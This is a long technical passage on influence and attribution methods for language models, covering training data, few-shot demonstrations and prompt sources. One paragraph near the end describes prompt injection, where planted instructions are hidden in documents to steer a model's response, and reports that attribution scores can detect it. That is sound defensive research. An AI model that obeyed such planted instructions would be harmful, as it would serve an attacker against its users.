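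At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact for a model trained on a mixed collection of public text, and at most 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. These figures are far above chance, since a fact may have as few as ten such sentences among five million. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences named only one part of the fact, and 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These two groups partly overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the rescaling of gradients, because a single name accounts for much of the gradient of a very short text.

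Removing the sentences also reduced the models' factual accuracy surprisingly little. Among the facts with enough support in its data, the Wikipedia model answered 659 correctly, and its counterpart trained without the deleted sentences still got 398 of those right. The filters may have missed some ways of naming people and places, but the second model could also have guessed many answers from the remaining text, for instance by associating a surname with a country. A top-ranked sentence that states one of these facts could therefore be a good source for the answer without being necessary for it.

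### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues had already found a gap between the texts that state a fact and those with the highest influence scores. They searched all of C4, the entire pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters, for texts that influenced 5,415 factual answers. Since they couldn't retrain the model, they took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single retrieved text, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They repeated this for each of the top ten texts:

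| Search method | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (similarity of meaning) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

TrackStar found fewer texts that supported the fact, but the texts it retrieved raised the probability of the answer by more than twice as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, an extra training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

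This test favours TrackStar because the effect of one small training step depends on how closely the gradients of the text and the query align, which is nearly what TrackStar computes. The test also measures how much a finished model would improve from more training on a text, rather than how much worse it would be if it had never been trained on it. If the model learned a fact from a text early in training, more training on that text may have little effect. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason fewer of the top texts stated the fact when the fact was very common.

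Some of the texts that don't state the fact are still plausible sources. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top text was about a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the top text gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Others look like plain errors. When the question was where Cadillac was founded, the top text was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and nostalgia.

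The texts that TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the queried fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. This is consistent with Grosse and colleagues' findings, because a text can state a fact in words quite different from the query's.

Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematics, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and a sample of five million pretraining documents. For the factual questions, they found the answer in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though the sample often contained relevant answers. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of only part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

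The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to explain or demonstrate a method. For 20 questions about the slope of a line between two points, the top 100 documents included a formula or program for calculating slopes in 16 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

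Fact tracing would count a document with a formula for slopes as a failure if it didn't contain the answer to the particular question, even though a student would need that formula to work out the answer. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample might have missed rare documents on which the answers depended, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They tested removal only in fine-tuning, where removing the most influential examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

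### Changing what the score measures

The texts that rank highest also depend on which output the researcher measures and how. Two studies of fine-tuned models show how much this choice can change the ranking.

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark from the invented facts described earlier. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, TRAK went from finding about 90% of the right documents to finding less than 10%, and EKFAC went from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

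Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to individual tokens. Usually only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document hides them among irrelevant ones. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token a probability of *p*, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The factor 1 − *p* also appeared in the formula for logistic regression. When the model has learned a fact well, it predicts the crucial token with near certainty, so that token contributes almost nothing to the score. Computing the gradients from the negative log-odds removes the factor.

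In one test of gradient similarity with distractors, the standard score recovered 1% of the right documents. This rose to 30% using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, 35% using negative log-odds, and 100% using both.

The model learned by minimising the usual loss, so the new score no longer follows from the derivation of influence functions. It still did better when Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents for another set of facts and retrained the model. With the largest number of documents removed, accuracy fell by 8% when they used TRAK's standard scores and by 40% when they used negative log-odds. For EKFAC, changing the loss and keeping only the top tokens increased the fall from 30% to 46%. The standard scores had evidently missed many documents that the answers depended on.

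In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which fine-tuning texts had given a model a general trait, such as malice, rather than one particular reply. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to such a trait. Kowal and colleagues measured each text's influence on activity along that direction instead of on the loss for a reply.

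In one example, a model trained on offensive opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Ranking texts by ordinary influence picked out groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while ranking them by influence on the malice direction picked out texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. For all four fine-tuning datasets, removing the texts with the highest scores on the malice direction and retraining made the models less malicious than removing those with the highest ordinary scores.

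The loss depends on every word of the reply, including its legal language, so selecting the legal texts wasn't necessarily a mistake. They may have helped the model produce that language, but they didn't answer the question that interested the researchers.

### Error or indirect support

When a highly ranked text doesn't contain the fact, either the method has made an error or the text supported the answer indirectly, and both happen. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, only certain documents could have taught the model the invented facts, so ranking other documents above them was an error. The podcast advertisement and the verbless fragments are probably errors too. But real pretraining data contain many clues to most facts, as Sindlinger and colleagues showed when their model kept 398 facts without the sentences that stated them.

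A text that mentions France but not Paris could make the answer "France" more likely after any question about a country. To check for this, a researcher could measure the text's influence on a false statement with the same ending, such as "Berlin is in France". If the influence is just as high, it does little to explain why the model gave the right answer for Paris.

A more direct test would remove the highly ranked texts that don't state the fact, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing random texts that mention the same names. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed the sentences that should matter and checked whether the scores would identify them, which can't show whether the other highly ranked sentences mattered too. The removal tests by Ruis, Yu and Kowal and their colleagues used the scores to choose what to remove, but all three involved fine-tuning, where retraining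 takes far less computation than in pretraining.

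## Demonstrations in a few-shot prompt

A *few-shot prompt* contains several demonstrations, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a query for the model to answer in the same way. The model uses these demonstrations without any change to its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*, so removing one requires no retraining.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a query a probability of 0.80 with all the demonstrations, 0.50 without demonstration A and 0.88 without demonstration B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the LOO influences are

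influence of A = ln(0.80/0.50) = +0.47

influence of B = ln(0.80/0.88) = −0.10

A is helpful for this query and B is slightly harmful.

Someone who plans to reuse a prompt will care more about its accuracy over many queries. A demonstration's influence on accuracy is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it. If the model answers 164 of 200 queries correctly with all the demonstrations and 158 without A, A's influence is +3 percentage points. This average can hide larger effects on single queries, since removing A may have made 16 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers correct. It also misses changes in probability that don't change the answer, such as the effect of removing B.

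Running a finished model twice on the same text gives almost identical probabilities, so there is no noise from different training runs. But the measured influence still depends on which queries are chosen. With 16 answers spoiled and 10 corrected, the standard error of A's influence is about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the influence itself.

### Side effects of deleting a demonstration

Deleting a demonstration also shortens the prompt, moves the later demonstrations forward and changes the balance of labels. Suppose a prompt has four reviews labelled positive, negative, positive and negative. Deleting the last one leaves more positive labels than negative ones and puts the query straight after a positive review. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (Nguyen and Wong, 2023) cites earlier findings that models tend to favour labels that are frequent in the prompt or appear near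 its end. The model may therefore become more likely to answer "positive" whatever the deleted review said.

Nguyen and Wong measured the effect of position with OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. They put 100 examples into prompts of four and tried all 24 orders of each prompt. Examples had more influence in later positions, with a difference of about 2 percentage points between the first and the last. But in *DETAIL* (2024), a demonstration with a wrong label did more damage in the middle of a 20-demonstration prompt than at either end.

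Averaging a demonstration's influence over several orders makes the estimate depend less on position, much as averaging over seeds makes a training example's estimated influence depend less on the seed. Four demonstrations have only 24 orders, but ten have over 3.6 million, so researchers have to sample orders for longer prompts.

Another option is to hide a demonstration's label and leave the rest of the prompt in place. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*, compared this with removing the whole demonstration. They wanted to give some demonstrations in a prompt more weight than others, without using extra labelled data to choose the weights. For each set of weights, they hid one demonstration at a time and checked how well the model could predict its label from the others. They then used the best-scoring weights to classify new film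 reviews. The accuracies below are averages over three models with 355 million to 2.7 billion parameters:

| What they hid when choosing the weights | Accuracy on new reviews |
|---|---|
| The label only | 78.8% |
| The whole demonstration, with a mask in its place | 77.0% |
| The whole demonstration, by deleting it | 64.1% |
| Nothing (ordinary prompt without weights) | 68.4% |

Masking a whole demonstration withholds the same information as deleting it, yet masking led to 13 points higher accuracy. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how deletion changes the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues similarly explain that a prompt with a missing demonstration differs too much from the final prompt.

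The experiment tested ways of choosing weights, so it doesn't show which method best measures a demonstration's importance. Hiding only the label also measures how much the model depends on the label, while LOO influence measures the effect of the whole demonstration. With the label hidden, the model can still read the review and learn what kind of text to expect.

### Averaging over random prompts

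Nguyen and Wong scored demonstrations by their average effect across many random prompts. For each of nine tasks, they took a pool of 400 labelled examples and built prompts from random selections of them. Every prompt for a task had the same number of demonstrations, usually as many as would fit, which ranged from 10 for questions about long passages to 52 for short science questions. They measured each prompt's accuracy on up to 200 other questions and scored each example by

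score = (average accuracy of prompts with the example) − (average accuracy of prompts without it)

On average, each example appeared in at least 30 prompts. They repeated the procedure for seven models with 6 to 30 billion parameters.

To check the scores, they divided each pool into five groups of 80, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then built new prompts from each group and tested them on up to 500 new questions. The table gives the accuracy with the highest-scoring group minus the accuracy with the lowest-scoring group, in percentage points:

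| Task | GPT-J | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 16.3 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 1.3 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | −5.8 | −8.4 | −1.7 | 10.8 |

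The 16.3-point gap is the largest reported. Across the nine tasks and four models, the median gap is about 2 points, and in 6 of the 36 cases the low-scoring group did better. The scores therefore predict which examples will help, but the effect is often small. The negative gaps for WSC may partly reflect chance, since that task had only 154 test questions.

On OpenBookQA, much of the gap came from harmful examples. LLaMA-13B answered 35.7% of questions correctly with random demonstrations, 42.7% with the 52 highest-scoring examples, and 22.9% with the 52 lowest-scoring ones.

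It is hard to tell from an example's text whether it will help. On a task about word meanings, the scores were unrelated to an example's length, its similarity to the queries or how predictable its text was to the model, though some low-scoring examples had wrong labels or odd wording, such as "flashlight" as a goal and "shines a light" as the way to achieve it. The rankings also varied between models. For any task, at most four examples ranked among the most helpful for all seven models, and the same was true of the most harmful. Rankings were more similar among models from the same family. The scores therefore measure how useful an example is to a particular model, and it may be less useful to another.

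### Removing an example or replacing it

Nguyen and Wong's score is not strictly LOO influence, because every prompt has the same number of demonstrations. A prompt without A always has another example in its place. Suppose each demonstration adds a fixed amount to the accuracy, whatever else is in the prompt. Deleting A then lowers the accuracy by A's own contribution, whereas their score becomes

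score of A = (contribution of A) − (average contribution of the other examples in the pool)

If A adds 1 point and every other example adds 2, A's LOO influence is +1 but its score is −1. A negative score means A is worse than its average replacement, although the prompt may still be better with A than with nothing in its place. The measure suits Nguyen and Wong's purpose of filling a prompt with good examples, and it keeps the prompt's size roughly constant. But the scores may not apply to prompts of other sizes. With fewer than about eight demonstrations, choosing examples by these scores sometimes worked less well than other methods.

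*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapts Data Shapley to prompts by adding demonstrations one at a time in random orders, which covers prompts of different sizes. One variant gives more weight to additions made while the prompt is short. When Llama 3 was used to detect toxic comments, the demonstrations with the highest values gave an accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 80.3% for those with the highest LOO scores. The demonstrations with the lowest values gave 21.0%, compared with 40.7% for those with the lowest LOO scores. The differences were smaller on the other tasks. As with training data, these values don't measure the effect of removing one demonstration from the full prompt.

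Testing each demonstration alone takes less work but can be misleading. *TraceICL* (Yilmaz, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) defines a demonstration's influence as the change in the model's output when it is removed, but estimates it by adding the demonstration to a prompt that has no others. These two changes can differ greatly, for instance if the prompt contains two copies of a useful demonstration. The paper's measure of change also has no sign, so it can't separate helpful demonstrations from harmful ones. In Nguyen and Wong's experiments, ranking examples by the model's accuracy with each one alone found harmful examples almost as well as Nguyen and Wong's own score did, but was little better than random choice at finding helpful ones.

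### Correct demonstrations that hurt

A demonstration can lower accuracy even if its label is right. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define a demonstration's utility as its LOO influence on the average loss. To separate utility from correctness, they edited demonstrations in ways that kept them correct. For example, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative.

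They gave 15 models prompts with 32 demonstrations and replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited versions. As a control, they instead replaced the reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." They averaged the results over 100 random choices of demonstrations. The table compares replacing none with replacing all, for queries that they had not edited:

| Model | No demonstrations | 32 original | 32 edited | 32 neutral |
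|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The smaller models did much worse with the edited demonstrations than with none, although every label was correct. The largest models in most families were barely affected. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of reversed statements leads a model to interpret ordinary reviews as reversed too. The neutral statements reduced accuracy much less, so the loss of useful demonstrations explains only part of the drop. But even the neutral statements made Llama-2-7B less accurate than it was with no demonstrations. A researcher who replaces a demonstration with filler to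 keep the prompt's length constant therefore can't assume that the filler has no effect.

The result often reversed when Qiu and colleagues edited the queries in the same way. On the edited queries, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 48.0% with the original demonstrations, 88.7% with the edited ones, and 93.6% with none, so the original demonstrations, though correct, lowered its accuracy. Eleven of the 15 models did better on edited queries with edited demonstrations, but three did worse, including Gemma-4-2B, which fell from 46.1% to 28.8%. Small models may fail to learn from demonstrations even when they match the queries.

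In other tasks, the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight logic demonstrations and shuffled their premises. On the hardest problems, this lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.6%, still above the 56.5% it reached without demonstrations. When the researchers added irrelevant numbers to 16 mathematics demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on complex problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%. The accuracy of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did not fall.

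These experiments measured replacements of at least a quarter of the demonstrations, never the removal of just one. Qiu and colleagues derive the sign of a single demonstration's influence from a simple model instead. Let *w* be the share of the language model's attention to its demonstrations, in a loose sense, that goes to one edited demonstration, and let *s* be the total share for all the edited ones. If the remaining demonstrations keep their relative shares after the removal, then

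new edited share = (*s* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

This is smaller than *s* whenever some demonstrations are unedited. If the loss rises with the share of edited demonstrations, removing an edited demonstration lowers the loss, so that demonstration is harmful.

Under the same model, removing a single demonstration would reveal little of the damage. If 24 of 32 demonstrations are edited and all have equal shares, removing one edited demonstration lowers the edited share from 75% to 74.2%. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.3% as the edited share rose from 50% to 75%. At that rate, removing one would raise accuracy by only about half a point. If all 32 are edited, removing one leaves the share at 100%, so the predicted influence is zero even though accuracy is at its lowest. The demonstrations mask one another's effects, as copies of a point do in a regression.

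### Treating in-context learning as a regression

Demonstrations don't change the model's parameters, so Koh and Liang's formula doesn't apply to them directly. *DETAIL* addresses this with a theory of in-context learning. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can perform gradient descent on a regression as it processes its prompt, given suitable parameters. If real models do something similar, one can treat the demonstrations as the training data of a small regression inside the model. The regression's input features are the model's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text.

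*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained networks that fill in a missing column of a table, such as a diagnosis in a table of patients. The demonstrations are rows with known answers, and there can be thousands. TICDA runs the network once, then estimates the influence of every row by fitting a *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

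They then apply Koh and Liang's formula to this regression. Let *xᵢ* be the network's representation of demonstration *i*, *yᵢ* its label as a number, and *b* the weights of the regression. Ridge regression minimises

½ Σ (*yⱼ* − *bᵀxⱼ*)² + (*λ*/2) ‖*b*‖²

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The Hessian is *H* = Σ *xⱼxⱼᵀ* + *λI*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Demonstration *i* has the residual *eᵢ* = *yᵢ* − *bᵀxᵢ* and a loss of ½*eᵢ*², whose gradient is −*xᵢeᵢ*. In the same way, a query with representation *x′* and residual *e′* has the gradient −*x′e′*. The factor 1/*n* disappears because this regression adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so the formula gives

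LOO influence ≈ (*x′ᵀH*⁻¹*xᵢ*) × *e′eᵢ*

The first factor measures how similar the two representations are, taking the other demonstrations into account. The second is positive when the regression makes errors in the same direction on the query and the demonstration. With several classes, the regression predicts a separate number for each class, and *e′eᵢ* becomes the sum of the products over all classes.

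When the demonstration is its own query, the formula becomes

self-influence ≈ *hᵢeᵢ*², where *hᵢ* = *xᵢᵀH*⁻¹*xᵢ*

Here *hᵢ* is the ridge version of leverage, so self-influence is leverage times the squared residual. It is highest for unusual rows whose labels the regression fits badly.

As in ordinary regression, the estimate is too small at high leverage. If the representations stay fixed, the exact effect of removal is

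exact self-influence = *hᵢeᵢ*² × (1 − *hᵢ*/2) / (1 − *hᵢ*)²

At a leverage of 0.01, the exact effect is 1.5% larger than the estimate, but at 0.5 it is three times as large. For the point (10, 5) in the earlier regression, which had no penalty, the estimate is 0.33 and the exact effect is 12.3.

The leverages add up to less than the number of features, so with 4,096 rows and 512 features their average is below 0.125, and the estimate is reasonable for most rows. A few-shot prompt might have only 20 demonstrations, while a language model's representations can have 4,096 features. Leverages can then approach 1, and Benihaddadene and colleagues warn that their estimate is inaccurate when there are fewer demonstrations than features.

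They also assume that removing one row leaves the representations of the others unchanged. This is not quite true, because the network computes each representation from the whole table. They tested the assumption by deleting single rows from tables of different sizes and rerunning a network called TabICL. The typical change in the remaining representations was 2.9% of their length with 512 rows, 0.5% with 4,096 and 0.24% with 8,192. These changes are small, but one row's effect on the regression also shrinks as the table grows, so the part the formula leaves out may still be large compared with the effect it estimates.

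### Testing the formula

Comparing the estimates with real removal tests both the regression and the assumption of fixed representations. Benihaddadene and colleagues removed every row in turn from contexts of up to 4,096 rows, using 38 datasets and two networks. They also gave wrong labels to 20% of the rows to see which methods would find them. In the table, agreement is the Spearman correlation with LOO influence measured by real removal. Detection is the probability that a mislabelled row ranks above a correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 0.5:

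| Method | Agreement, TabDPT | Agreement, TabICL | Detection, TabDPT | Detection, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICDA self-influence | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DemoShapley with eight random orders | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| DETAIL | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Real removal | – | – | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Self-influence agrees fairly well with real removal and works well for finding wrong labels. The score that estimates a row's influence on other queries agrees less well with real removal, at only 0.33 on TabICL. The evidence therefore supports using TICDA to find suspicious rows more than using it to explain what a particular prediction depends on.

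The scores can also help to clean a table for a different network. Benihaddadene and colleagues ranked rows with TabICL, removed the lower half and gave the rest to TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3's accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, rose from 59.0% to 64.4%, while removing half the rows at random lowered it to 56.6%. This suggests that the scores partly measure a row's general quality, not just how much one network relies on it.

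DETAIL's negative agreement may have to do with its penalty term. Benihaddadene and colleagues point out that DETAIL includes the full penalty in each demonstration's loss, so its score estimates the effect of removing the demonstration and the penalty together. In the notation above, DETAIL's gradient for demonstration *i* is −*xᵢeᵢ* + *λb*. Because the total gradient is zero at the minimum, this equals the sum of *xⱼeⱼ* over all the other demonstrations. In a table of 1,000 rows, the gradients for any two rows share 998 of their 999 terms, which makes the rows harder to tell apart.

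DETAIL was designed for short language-model prompts and did better on them. The tests in *DETAIL* mostly ran two language models, Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b, on prompts with 20 demonstrations. Letters such as A and B replaced the usual labels, so the models had to learn what each one meant from the prompt. Removing the highest-scoring demonstrations for a query lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones. Removing the lowest-scoring ones lowered it more slowly or raised it.

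A test with Vicuna-7b used separate sets of queries to compute the scores and to measure accuracy. Keeping the ten demonstrations with the highest scores gave accuracies 3 to 14 points higher than keeping ten at random, depending on the dataset. Scores from Vicuna-7b also helped to choose demonstrations for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy was 17.9 points higher on average than with random choices. Like TICDA's scores, these scores appear to reflect some qualities of a demonstration that matter to more than one model.

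*DETAIL* also reports that LOO scores were hardly better than chance at finding four wrong labels among 20 demonstrations, while its own self-influence scores found them much sooner. This comparison is not quite fair to LOO. Each prompt had a single query, and the LOO scores measured changes in the loss on the model's output. A demonstration with a wrong label may have little effect on one query, particularly if the other demonstrations compensate for it. A LOO score near zero is then correct, even though it doesn't reveal the wrong label. Self-influence measures how well the other demonstrations support a label, which is closer to the task of finding mistakes.

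### Does the model really work like a regression?

The removal tests give only limited support to the idea that in-context learning works like ridge regression. They show that the scores often pick out useful demonstrations, but the scores could do this even if the model used the demonstrations in some other way. The mathematical results show that a transformer can perform this kind of regression, but not that an ordinary language model learns to do so. The theory has a stronger basis in *DETAIL*'s first experiment, which used a small transformer built to resemble those in the mathematical work. The model learned from the prompt which letters stood for handwritten 0s and 1s. As the theory predicts, its accuracy fell faster when the researchers removed the images with the highest scores than when they removed those with the lowest.

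TICDA's results on TabICL are a more demanding test. The method uses the representations from before the layers that perform in-context learning, so the regression has to approximate those layers. If it did this well and the representations barely changed, its scores for other queries should agree closely with real removal. An agreement of 0.33 suggests that the regression leaves out much of what the layers do. Small changes in the representations, or noise in very small effects, could also explain part of the disagreement.

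Language models differ from a simple regression in two further ways. A ridge regression with no data predicts zero for every class, but Llama-2-7B classified 96.4% of Qiu and colleagues' reviews correctly with no demonstrations. With familiar labels such as "positive", much of the answer can come from what the model learned in training. *DETAIL* avoids this by using meaningless labels, so its results may not apply to ordinary prompts. The order of the demonstrations also affects how language models use them, but order makes no difference to a regression unless the representations reflect it.

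A more direct test would remove demonstrations, let the model recompute its representations after each removal, and compare its predictions with the regression's. If the two sets of predictions changed together, the regression would describe the model's response to its demonstrations well.

Running the model 21 times gives the exact LOO influences for a prompt with 20 demonstrations, so the regression is unnecessary. The formula is more useful for tables with thousands of rows. TICDA scored every row in under three seconds, at least a hundred times faster than removing each one in turn.

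## Passages, suggestions and tool results in a prompt

A language model's prompt may include web pages added by a search assistant, an answer suggested by a user, or a result returned by a tool such as a calculator. *Context attribution* scores each of these pieces, usually called *sources*, by its effect on the response. As before, the usual score is how far the log probability of the original response falls when the source is removed.

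The score is the sum of the changes for all the tokens in a response, so scores for responses of different lengths are hard to compare. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the same score to an AI agent's steps, but divides the total by the number of tokens.

The alternative is to remove the source and have the model write a new response. This takes more computation, and the response can vary by chance, so researchers have to repeat it. But keeping the old response can hide a source's effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a passage that gives a man's year of birth and a model that responds, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When they score the second sentence, the first stays in place, so the model can still work out the age without the passage. The passage then gets little credit for the age, although a model writing a new response without it would probably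 give neither fact.

The same thing can happen with agents. If an agent searches the web and acts on the result, deleting the result from the record leaves the later steps it led to in place. The score then measures how much the last step depends on the search result given the steps in between, not what the agent would have done without the search.

### Faster removal with AttriBoT

Scoring every sentence of a long prompt takes many runs, so Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for approximating the scores. They tested it mainly on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which answered questions about Wikipedia articles and research papers. They could also compute the exact scores and check each shortcut against them, which is rarely possible for training data.

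The first shortcut reuses stored calculations. A language model processes text from left to right, and the numbers it computes for each token depend only on the text before it. When a researcher removes the 60th of 100 sentences, the calculations for the first 59 are still valid. The shortcut saves about half of the computation in theory and made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice. The scores are the same apart from rounding errors.

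The second shortcut removes whole paragraphs first, then removes single sentences from the paragraphs that mattered most. Suppose the 100 sentences form ten paragraphs of equal length. Removing each sentence in turn means processing 100 × 99 = 9,900 sentences. Removing each paragraph in turn means processing 10 × 90 = 900 sentences. The next step keeps only the top two paragraphs and removes each of their 20 sentences in turn, which adds 20 × 19 = 380. The total is 1,280 sentences, about an eighth as many.

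This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the two had a correlation of 0.97. They would differ when sentences repeat each other, but such sentences were evidently too rare in this dataset to lower the correlation much.

The third shortcut uses a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the small one only calculates how probable that response is with and without each sentence. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. These correlations are averages over many sentences, and a small model may still need a passage for a fact that the large one learned in training.

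Having the large model rescore a shortlist chosen with the small model can reduce such errors. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a shortlist of ten sentences included 85% of those that scored unusually high with the large one.

Combining shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster. At that speed, AttriBoT still identified the highest-scoring sources better than the other methods tested, and scoring a response took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Its agreement with people's judgments of which sentences supported the answer fell by only 10%. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies theoretically how many runs are enough to guarantee a good approximation of all the leave-one-out scores at once, provided the model's responses are stable in a certain sense.

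### Random removals with ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at once. In each run it keeps or drops every source with equal probability and records the probability *p* of the original response. It then fits a linear equation to the results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *w₀* + the sum of *wᵢ* over the sources included

The weight *wᵢ* is the score of source *i*. The log-odds on the left can take any value, which suits a linear equation better than a probability between 0 and 1. As with datamodels, a penalty sets most of the weights to zero, but each data point comes from running a trained model instead of training a new one.

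The penalty lets ContextCite score more sources than there are runs. If only a few sources matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article with 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs to find that two sentences accounted for most of the response. Removing both had about the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one alone.

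A weight differs from a leave-one-out score because it averages over prompts in which about half of the other sources are missing. For example, the two passages that gave the year a bridge opened each have a leave-one-out influence of zero. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with at least one of them in the prompt and 0.1 with neither, an equation fitted to random removals, without the penalty, gives each passage a weight of about 2.2, which is half of their joint effect on the log-odds.

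This advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. With five copies, a run drops all of them once in 32 times on average, so there is about a 36% chance that none of 32 runs shows their effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear equation to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random removals to check its predictions.

Methods were compared by removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measuring how much the log probability of the response fell. No method can beat leave-one-out when one source is removed, because the test measures exactly what leave-one-out computes. When three or five are removed, leave-one-out can miss sources that repeat each other. *MaxShapley* (2025), a paper on fairly crediting the sources of AI-generated search answers, lists this as a weakness.

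The comparison covered two language models and three tasks: answering questions about Wikipedia articles, answering questions that combine several documents, and summarizing news. With only 32 random removals, ContextCite generally matched or outperformed leave-one-out and scores based on gradients, similarity of meaning, and *attention* (the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens). It also predicted the effects of other random removals well. ContextCite saves more model runs on longer texts. The Wikipedia articles had 166 sentences on average, so leave-one-out needed about 167 runs, but the news articles averaged only 32 sentences, so ContextCite saved almost no runs on a typical one.

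Which method looks better depends largely on the test. Liu and colleagues judged methods by their agreement with leave-one-out scores and found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. Trinh and colleagues later compared both methods using three language models and the same three tasks. Removing AttriBoT's top source had the larger effect in six of the nine cases. AttriBoT's shortcuts presumably explain the other three, because no method can beat exact leave-one-out on this test. ContextCite predicted the effects of random removals better in all nine cases.

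Both kinds of score can help find a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one apparent failure, a model refused to summarise an article, and the top-ranked sentence was about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause. The same instruction planted in two documents would be harder to find by removing one source at a time.

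### When the model already knows the answer

A source can also score near zero because the model learned the same information in training. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 without a passage and 0.97 with it, so the passage's influence is 1.17. After further training on documents that state the same fact, the probability without the passage might be 0.95, which lowers the influence to 0.02. The passage supports the answer as well as before, but the model no longer depends on it.

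Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what the models had learned. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages, three from documents they used for fine-tuning and three from documents they held out. They applied four attribution methods to three language models before and after fine-tuning.

Even before fine-tuning, a passage was often sufficient without being necessary. With Qwen3-32B, keeping only the passage that AttriBoT ranked first preserved 56% of the accuracy gained from including all six. Removing that passage and keeping the other five lost only 7% of the gain.

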